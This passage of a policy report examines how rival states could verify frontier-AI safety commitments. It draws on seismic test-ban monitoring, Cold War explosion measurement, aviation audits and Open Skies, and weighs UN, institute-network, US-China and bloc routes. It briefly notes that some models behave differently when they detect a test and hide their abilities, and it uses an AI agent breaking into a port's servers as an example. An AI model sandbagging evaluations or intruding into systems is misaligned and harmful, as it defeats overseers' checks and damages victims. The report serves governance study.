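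China may be reluctant to accept IFP's programme because the same report recommends stricter chip controls and better intelligence on foreign AI, partly to extend the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that equipment from the programme would serve the same purpose. Designing the equipment jointly would help, and Bucknall and colleagues include verification research among the subjects they consider suitable for rivals to share.

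In a September letter, American state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up an agreed framework for pacing immediately, without waiting for a treaty (New York State Assembly, 2026). Companies could start with rules they can check among themselves, but the US government couldn't learn what was happening in China from a private agreement among American firms.

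### Which forums work on verification

No official forum is known to be building verification tools. The UN has come closest to examining the subject directly. Its science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) describes software records, hardware checks and whistleblower protection, and concludes that companies' own reports can't replace outside oversight. The brief doesn't start a programme, and neither the Global Dialogue nor WAICO has announced one. The Network improves tests but has no joint project on proving that a country used them honestly.

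The talks between the United States and China haven't reached the stage of checking compliance. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the two countries' emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents wasn't yet operating. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two governments haven't explained how their reported understanding on human involvement in military decisions would work.

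Unofficial work is further ahead. Cankaya found almost nobody in mainland China working on how to verify AI treaties, but that may be starting to change. On 24 November 2026, Chinese, American and other researchers published a joint paper through the Safe AI Forum, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that a rival can check through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. It concludes that some methods are more mature than others, and that they need further research, testing and discussion with governments and companies before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

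## How did earlier rivals build shared technical systems?

In 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a way to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, twenty years before governments adopted one. AI verification is at a similar stage, with designs and pilots but no agreement to verify. The seismologists' work tests whether technical cooperation can start before a political deal. Three other cases test whether rivals can measure each other's secret systems, whether nearly every state will accept an outside review, and whether limiting what inspectors see can sustain an agreement.

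| Case | Who began it | What they measured | What states revealed | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Sweden | Seismic waves | Readings from their own stations | 20 years to a treaty | Monitoring works, but the treaty is not in force |
| Joint Verification Experiment | The United States and the Soviet Union | The size of one explosion in each country | Test sites and their geology | Nine months | An old treaty took effect in 1990 |
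| Aviation safety audits | A UN agency, after American pressure | How well states supervise aviation | Laws, staffing and licensing files | Seven years to compulsory audits | Still running |
| Open Skies Treaty | The United States | Military forces and sites, from the air | Their territory, at limited resolution | Ten years from signature to taking effect | The United States and Russia left |

### Twenty years of seismic trials

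Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both send out waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away, so monitoring a test ban requires a way to tell them apart.

Governments had a stake from the start in how easily nuclear tests could be detected. In September 1957 the United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear test. The US Atomic Energy Commission later announced that nobody had detected it beyond 400 km. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, according to *The GSE Story* (2025), a history by Console, an Italian member of the expert group. The Commission also built American nuclear weapons, and a test ban looked less practical if tests were hard to detect.

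Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 and discussed a British plan to detect nuclear tests with 160 to 170 listening posts, which were never built. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of events the posts could not identify. The Soviet side estimated about 20 such events a year and the American side about 100.

After another expert meeting in 1973, Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Scientists from 27 countries attended at least one of its first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but attended a later one, and China was taking part by 1986.

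The group's task was limited to specifying a network of stations, a way to send their data and centres to process it. It didn't negotiate a ban or decide whether anyone had broken one. According to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986), all participants would have access to the data, and each government would draw its own conclusions. Both superpowers could therefore join without accepting anyone else's judgement on violations.

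The experts also limited how much data each country had to send. Stations routinely reported a few measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and sent the full recording only on request. The early reports travelled by telex over a network that weather services already used, so the group didn't have to build its own.

It ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

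| Trial | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | 45 after one year | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary after one year | Arlington, Virginia |

The second trial was useful partly because it exposed so many faults. Fewer than 2 per cent of messages had format errors, but a fifth of the signal reports arrived late, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Analysts matched fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. The four centres worked from shared data, but only about 40 per cent of the events in their final bulletins appeared in all four. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and few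 were in Africa or South America.

For 15 years, the group worked on detecting and locating seismic events, which was less likely to start a political argument than telling explosions from earthquakes. It still hadn't addressed that second problem, the one that mattered most to governments.

For the third trial, the group replaced the competing centres with a single centre staffed by scientists from many countries. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper from a Norwegian seismic institute, reports that one centre could handle the data but that recruiting countries was harder and much slower than expected. New participants often needed money, equipment and training from another government. Experts who knew the system but didn't run it evaluated the results.

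### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994. They ended without consensus on 9 August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote a month later, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications were missing at the end of August 2026, including those of the United States, China and India, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force, although Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the number of parties to 179.

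The monitoring system operates anyway. Besides seismic stations, it has sensors for radioactive material and for sound in air and water. At the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations (91 per cent) were certified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty.

Countries holding up the treaty have helped to build the system. China gained another certified station in 2025. Arms Control Association's *Russia Completes Last IMS Station* (2024) reports that Russia has finished the last of its 32 stations. In February 2026 the United States installed one in Antarctica, according to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*. A station gives its host useful data about other countries and doesn't by itself stop the host from testing, so hosting one is probably easier to accept than ratification.

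Floyd (2026), the head of the organisation, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the system can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. It has detected every test that North Korea declared, but that record can't show how many small secret tests it missed. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing, and both denied it. If the alleged explosions were small enough, the stations couldn't confirm them or rule them out.

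It is less clear how much the expert group did to bring about the treaty. The CTBTO credits it with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments had little interest in one. The end of the Cold War was surely a bigger cause. But when negotiators met, they had a tested design to write into the treaty, and they finished in less than three years.

### Measuring bombs at each other's test sites

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States didn't ratify it, and in the 1980s it said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

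Part of the dispute was about rock. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, using a formula that looks roughly like this:

magnitude = site constant + 0.8 × log₁₀(kilotons)

The rock at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb would register about 0.4 magnitude units higher there. Because magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, using the Nevada constant for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of about 3.2. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 470 kilotons. American officials corrected for geology, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

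Scientists outside government acted before the two governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic instruments near Semipalatinsk. In December 1987 the governments agreed to design a joint experiment. Teams from both countries measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

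To measure the size of an explosion, the American government preferred to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how large the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements, which didn't require foreigners beside the bomb. The two governments used both methods at both sites, so each could compare its preferred method with the other's.

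Each side had to let foreign scientists into a secret site and tell them about its geology. A cable so close to a bomb can also pick up electrical signals that give clues about the bomb's design, so the procedures included equipment to block those signals. The visitors were there to measure the explosion's size, and the hosts could hide almost everything else.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress. Soviet policy had also become much more open under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the experiment would have been very hard to arrange in 1980. The two countries made little use of the new rules because the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992.

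For AI, the experiment supports joint calibration more than joint weapons testing. Differences in test settings correspond to the differences in rock in the experiment, and rivals could measure the effect of those settings on an open model.

### Aviation audits that nearly every state accepts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for international flights, has 193 member states. It grew out of a convention that 52 countries signed in Chicago in 1944. ICAO spent decades without some of the states it most needed, since the Soviet Union joined only in 1970 and the People's Republic of China began to take part in 1974.

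The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) spent decades setting standards without regularly checking whether states followed them. In 1990 a Colombian airliner crashed near New York. Two years later the United States began assessing other countries' aviation authorities and restricting airlines from countries that failed. Many governments preferred an international review to an American one. ICAO started voluntary assessments in the mid-1990s and compulsory audits in 1999.

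The auditors examine governments rather than individual aircraft. They ask several hundred standard questions about a country's laws, inspectors, licences and accident investigations, then calculate a score:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 questions scores 70 per cent, which is roughly the recent world average. It has to open its files, but doesn't have to reveal how a manufacturer designs an engine. The convention excludes military aircraft, the most sensitive subject.

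ICAO can't ground an airline, but its audits matter because other governments and passengers act on them. An audit of Thailand found serious weaknesses in 2015, and Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand rebuilt its system for certifying airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

This pressure is weaker against a large country that other governments have already cut off. In 2022 ICAO issued a warning about Russia, which had put leased foreign aircraft on its own register after invading Ukraine. Russian airlines kept flying many of those planes at home.

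A similar audit for AI could check whether State A in the port example requires developers to report a break-in, employs people who can read an agent's logs, and has ever enforced its rules. It wouldn't have to examine the model itself. But a good score would show only that State A had a competent regulator, and the next version of the agent might still break into a port.

### Agreed cameras, then two withdrawals

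President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the idea as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. The treaty did not take effect until 2002, after Russia ratified it.

The Open Skies Treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. States could use only types of sensor that every member could buy. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before a flight or insist on supplying its own, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Other members could obtain copies of the images. A government that made an accusation could therefore show its evidence, which is often impossible with spy satellite images.

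Members of the Open Skies Treaty completed more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021 after failing to get guarantees that America's allies wouldn't pass images of Russia to Washington. The other 32 members stayed.

The United States and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty after a dispute that was mainly about where the planes could fly and who would receive the pictures. The cameras worked, so better sensors wouldn't have kept either country in the treaty. American satellites also provided more information than the treaty's cameras, so the United States lost less by leaving than allies without satellites did. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if its most powerful members had better private intelligence than the shared checks provided.

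### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All four cases relied on objects that changed slowly. A 10-kiloton explosion produced much the same signal in 1976 as in 1996, so old seismic records stayed useful. AI tests become outdated much faster because models improve quickly, as they have on written biology tasks. If an expert group took eight years to prepare its first AI trial, as the seismologists did for theirs, it would be testing systems that nobody used any more.

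Some of that delay would not recur, because the seismologists had to work with telex lines and paper records. The Network's members ran their first joint AI test only six months after the Seoul statement. But an AI test probably can't be kept useful for ten years, so a framework would have to keep its procedures for reporting and comparing results while replacing the tests.

Private ownership of AI developers has a precedent in aviation, where most airlines and aircraft makers are also companies. ICAO audits the governments that supervise them. The nuclear cases are a poor guide on this point. Washington and Moscow owned the bombs and could order their laboratories to cooperate, whereas the American government has no general licensing power over AI developers. Many countries would have to create AI regulators before an outside body could audit them.

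Copying is a harder problem because nobody can reliably track or recall a model's weights once people have copied them. An airliner, by contrast, has a registration number, and a nuclear test site can't be duplicated overnight. For AI, a system like ICAO's could check only whether a state supervised its developers before release.

Most importantly, no natural signal reveals what an AI system can do. Seismic waves from an explosion cross borders whether or not a government agrees. During the Cold War, the United States paid for a large array of instruments in Norway to detect Soviet explosions. PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, reports that when researchers later compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records, they found it had registered every test. A training run produces heat and uses electricity, but neither shows whether the model can design a virus. Most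 of the other evidence is on the developer's computers.

A bomb also releases the same energy whether or not anyone is measuring it, while some models behave differently when they detect a test. A state could still hide a small explosion from seismologists by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which would muffle it. Researchers could use known physics to calculate roughly how much this would help, but nobody can yet do the same for a model that hides its abilities.

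AI incidents are a partial exception. When an agent breaks into a foreign server, it often leaves traces on a machine that its developer doesn't control. State B can examine the port's records without State A's permission, much as Norway could record a Soviet test. The records may be incomplete or false, but they give rivals some independent evidence to start from.

### What an AI expert group could copy

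Incident reporting is therefore the best place to use the seismologists' methods. Governments could send a short standard report for every case that met an agreed definition, and hand over detailed logs only on request. Each government would decide for itself what had happened. They could practise with invented incidents, as the seismologists practised with earthquakes, to check whether reports reached the right office in time.

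They should also expect the first results to be embarrassing. If four centres received the same logs and agreed on only 40 per cent of the cases, that would be a reason to improve the forms before a real crisis. Full agreement might mean the trial was too easy.

Poorer countries would need support from the start. In the 1984 trial, the American data centre sent in readings for several countries, including Kenya and Bolivia, at least part of the time. This filled gaps in coverage but left those countries dependent on a superpower to transmit their evidence. Training local staff, which came later, was a better model, although it took longer.

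Some governments still consider the group worth copying. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group to verify nuclear disarmament, according to *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, published by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. It would develop methods without designing a system for a particular treaty, and its supporters say the work is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it. An AI group with the same limits could start while the United States and China still disagreed about thresholds.

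These cases probably make cooperation look easier than it is, because people forget the many systems that governments never built. One of those, the Geneva plan of 1958, also had scientific support. Even the successful group waited 18 years for negotiations to open, and its members could not make governments want a treaty. AI researchers may have more useful tools ready when negotiations open, but they have no reason to assume they will also have 18 years to prepare.

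## Which route could bring in most countries?

A framework for AI could start in several places, whereas seismologists who wanted a test ban had one obvious forum, the disarmament conference in Geneva. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, think tanks and companies argued for four routes: building it in the UN, widening the Network, beginning with a US-China agreement that others may join, and letting separate blocs keep their own systems and recognise each other's tests.

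The UN could bring in the most countries, though mainly for shared terms and incident reports. Rules on the most capable models would depend on the United States and China whichever route came first.

| Route | Frontier states | Open to all | Technical depth | Speed | If a major power leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | China in favour, US against a governing role | Yes, for UN members | Low so far | 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue | Work continues, but not with that power's companies |
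| Wider Network | US in, China out | Not at present | Highest of the four | 20 months from founding to first guidance | Published methods remain; if the US left, most frontier developers would be outside |
| US-China first | Both | Only if the text lets others join | Low so far, could be high | Fast if both presidents want it | Collapses, unless others have joined |
| Blocs with recognition | Both, in different blocs | Most states could join one | Varies by bloc | Blocs exist, recognition between rivals doesn't | Recognition lapses, each bloc keeps its rules |

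### Build it in the UN

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains the most complete plan for working through the UN. Nearly every government already belongs to the UN, so nobody has to decide whom to invite, and a state that helped make a rule has less excuse for ignoring it. Under the plan, the General Assembly would mandate a new platform, based on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, to set standards and oversee how states apply them. Conventions would gradually introduce binding duties.

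Under the plan, states would agree on a scale of AI risks, like the one that grades nuclear accidents from 1 to 7, and would warn each other urgently of serious incidents. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the gravest would go to heads of government. Countries with leading developers would have heavier duties than poor ones. The platform would keep assessing each country's compliance, so that breaking promises would at least do some harm to a government's reputation. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) likewise favours a roadmap anchored in the UN, with steps in a set order.

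The United States has rejected global governance of AI, which clearly includes a UN platform with powers of oversight. Supporters could answer that the General Assembly can proceed anyway, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. That would bring in most countries but leave out the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

A better route is to give the UN a smaller job. One speaker at the Brookings discussion in July 2026 saw its role as coordinating existing institutions instead of producing new frameworks. The US government could probably accept that.

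The UN also has no seat for Taiwan. This hardly matters for a glossary but would matter a lot for verification that relied on tracking chips. Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the American supply chain alliance, in a separate joint statement. China would surely resist a similar arrangement at the UN.

### Widen the Network

Government institutes could also create standards without negotiating a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the steps. Institutes test models together, find out where their methods differ, and agree on the best way to run a particular test. The method becomes an international standard when each country writes it into its own rules.

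Developers would have a reason to help, because they don't want to arrange access differently for every government or supply the same evidence repeatedly. The institutes could also specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing the models' capabilities in biology.

In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a global body that the United States would lead and China could join, perhaps by linking CAISI with safety institutes around the world, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and has China as a member.

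The Network still has ten members, the same number as when it began in November 2024, and this idea would require it to grow faster. Regional seats could speed up its growth. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute that would provide research, testing and training for the whole continent. If the institute held a seat on behalf of all 54 African members of the UN, as the EU does for its 27 countries, the Network would represent 88 states instead of 35, or 46 per cent of the UN's members. But unlike the EU, the institute would have no power to make the countries it represented apply a test.

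China would be harder to bring in. Its most likely representative, the China AI Safety and Development Association, did not seem equipped to test frontier models itself when the Carnegie Endowment studied it in 2025. The United States, which wants the Network to promote American values, may not want China in it either.

China could take part in the public work on methods, perhaps as an observer, without joining exercises that use sensitive techniques. This would address much of the security concern, but it would not make American officials more willing to invite China, and nothing suggests that China has asked for an invitation.

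### Begin with the United States and China

An agreement between these two governments would immediately cover almost all the leading developers. Two parties can also agree on a text faster than 193 can. Other states could join later to receive warnings and gain a say in revisions.

Advocates differ widely on what the United States and China should agree to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, and it includes a full example text of the agreement. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that verification might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

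*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) is one of the more cautious proposals. Technical officials from the two countries would meet regularly, without negotiating, to share how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons advice and failures in critical infrastructure. The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. These exchanges could slowly grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries, with no power to regulate.

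Few specialists on US-China relations support the ambitious version. Sheehan doubts that binding agreements are possible yet, and the Carnegie Endowment rejects both a grand bargain and any trade of chips for safety promises. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted.

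Neither country has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models, according to the Asia Society. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in the subject. Even willing negotiators might therefore struggle to find a counterpart with the authority to keep a promise.

Cautious advocates can answer that a country may share a safety method simply because it benefits when its rival uses that method. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recall, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, and no bargain was necessary. This is a good argument for exchanging methods but a weaker one for thresholds, because a developer that delays a model loses more if its rival doesn't delay too.

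Other countries may also resent a text that two powers wrote for them. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted matching drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and about 190 states eventually joined. But China and France waited until 1992, and India has never joined, objecting that the treaty gives lasting privileges to the countries that already had the bomb. India has stayed out of both the Network and WAICO, so it would probably object again. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving later members an equal vote on changes.

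### Keep separate blocs and recognise each other's tests

The fourth route lets each country keep its own laws. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one government accepts certificates issued in another's territory, so a company doesn't have to repeat the test. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes such agreements between the United States, the EU and Asian countries. A system approved in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline for safety and ethics.

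Grouping countries into blocs would make mutual recognition of tests manageable. If all 193 UN members recognised each other's tests separately, they would need 18,528 bilateral agreements, while four blocs would need six.

OpenAI has proposed one such bloc. At the G7 summit in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international standards forum that the United States might lead. Lehane later described it as a place for democratic countries to set standards, which he hoped would help them keep access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models the week before the summit, which strengthened the case for the forum. In July, Altman wrote that the forum should make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate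 and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Making access to frontier models depend on a common test gives governments a stronger reason to join than any UN declaration does. A ministry that needs a model for its hospitals or cyber defences may accept the test to keep its access. OpenAI would also gain, since it sells some of these models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the companies' proposal only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them.

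A forum limited to democracies would be narrower than the bodies its supporters cite, both of which include China. Altman mentioned the IAEA, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

The other American-led groups have similar limits. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to VOA. It commits them to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings. The Global Partnership on AI has admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia, but the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026) ties further growth to "shared values", a condition that China might not meet or want to meet.

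Recognition works when governments trust each other's laboratories, and between these blocs they mostly don't. If Washington accepted a Chinese safety certificate, it would rely on a Chinese tester's honesty about a Chinese model. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would deepen the division, and thought the United States and China might split on standards for agents.

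*Physical AI* recommends compatible safety evidence, which offers a way around this. An American regulator could read a Chinese test report, see exactly how the laboratory ran the test, and still refuse the product. That is much easier to accept than full recognition. It also means the blocs would need common rules for reporting tests before they could recognise anything.

### How many states each layer needs

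The five layers need very different numbers of members to be useful, so one route doesn't have to deliver them all. These are rough judgements of the smallest group each layer needs.

| Layer | Smallest useful group | What further members add |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Two states | Fewer disputes and comparable statistics |
| Test methods | Two or three states with capable laboratories, including the US and China | More languages and more independent checks |
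| Incident reports | Two states for a first channel, nearly all for full coverage | Warnings for more of the potential victims |
| Risk thresholds | Every state with a frontier developer, so two in 2026 | Coverage of developers close behind |
| Verification | The same two, plus Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for chips | Access to data centres elsewhere |

Incident reporting gains most from wide membership. If every member of the Network and WAICO used the same form, the system would cover 72 states, or about 37 per cent of UN members. If an American or Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a server in any other UN member state, the victim's government would be outside the system.

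Coverage is worse if the firm using the agent could also be in any country, because investigators then need records from both countries. With 72 members, both countries would be members in only 14 per cent of possible pairs, compared with 60 per cent with 150 members. These percentages are only a guide, because real incidents will cluster in countries with many computers, but a reporting system limited to the richest countries would still leave many cases unexplained.

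A hundred extra signatures would add little to an agreement on thresholds if one state developing frontier AI stayed out. Verification depends partly on a few countries and partly on wide participation, since the few that make chips could help to track new hardware, but a hidden data centre might be almost anywhere.

### Why a small group may not stay sufficient

Two states can control the most dangerous models only while few others can obtain similar ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at roughly four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

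On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. If an open model took three to eight months to catch up, anyone could expect to download a comparable model between early July and early December. An agreement among the owners of closed models would have given defenders that long to repair their software, but after that it would have needed many more members.

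The lag may be longer for particular skills, because a model can do well on public benchmarks and still be much worse at a long cyberattack.

Once an open model is available, a developer in any country with enough chips can adapt it and remove its safeguards. Far more countries could host an adapted copy than have companies that train frontier models, so the number of governments with something to regulate could rise quickly even if no new company trained a frontier model from scratch.

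China's participation therefore matters more than its second place suggests. Almost all its leading models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so a group of American allies couldn't stop their release. If Chinese developers move further towards staged releases, the gap could widen and a small group would stay effective for longer.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests regulating the platforms where people download open models. American law would require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed a US safety test. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. The checks would cover the most convenient sources but not copies on servers elsewhere. Beijing might also see them as an attack on its companies' main way of winning users abroad, particularly as the United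 States doesn't restrict its own open models this way.

### A minimum package, traced through the forums

A package small enough for any of these routes could consist of a page of shared risk terms, a one-page incident form, and rules on what a test report must contain. It would set no thresholds and require no inspections.

One route is for countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks. The International AI Safety Report already sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and participants in the Brookings discussion said the same categories appear in Chinese AI law. The UN's scientific panel could draft a short glossary from these categories for the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report, but a glossary probably wouldn't count as a recommendation.

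The Dialogue could discuss the glossary but has no procedure for signing it. The G20 could adopt it, as it adopted the OECD's principles in 2019. Britain, which coordinates the Network, is due to chair the G20 in 2027. ISO and the IEC could then turn the terms into a formal vocabulary and spread them through national standards bodies. Drafters would struggle to agree on one definition of "systemic risk", because the EU can't easily change the definition in its own law. The glossary could list both meanings under separate names. It would also need a footnote on "super intelligence", the term the Americans want to use.

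The United States and China have the strongest reason to draft the incident form, since their incident channel needs one. They could start from the OECD's categories for incidents, which the G7 is also trying to spread through its reporting scheme. Once the two governments had used the form, the UN could offer it to every country, and members of both the Network and WAICO could adopt it.

*Physical AI* suggests that a good test of such a form is whether investigators can follow an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible or revealing secrets unnecessarily. In the port case, the form would have to pass the model's identity from the developer to State B, but not the developer's code.

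Incident reporting would stall inside countries. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had suitable institutions, but that cross-border information exchange and exercises were among the clearest gaps. The United States still has no general federal duty to report incidents, although New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an incident. Companies could report voluntarily at first, but they would have a reason to leave out embarrassing cases.

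The Network has already drafted most of the test-reporting rules in its guidance. A report would name the exact version of the model, the tools and time it had, the number of attempts, the scoring method and how often people checked an AI judge. In the port case, State B would see at once why its test gave a different result from State A's.

Members could adopt the rules in their own testing. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it could ask these companies to let it report all their results in the same format. CAICT could use the format in China and offer it to the organisations that join its evaluation initiative. SC 42 could later make the format an international standard, with the United States and China both voting.

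The first obstacle to the rules would probably be authorship, because China had no part in writing the Network's guidance and might prefer a standard of its own. Sending the text to SC 42 early would give Chinese experts a chance to change it, but would delay the rules by perhaps three years.

American adoption isn't certain either. The June 2026 executive order on early access to models doesn't directly mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role. Even if CAISI fully followed the reporting rules, the agencies with the earliest access to a model could use a different system or publish nothing.
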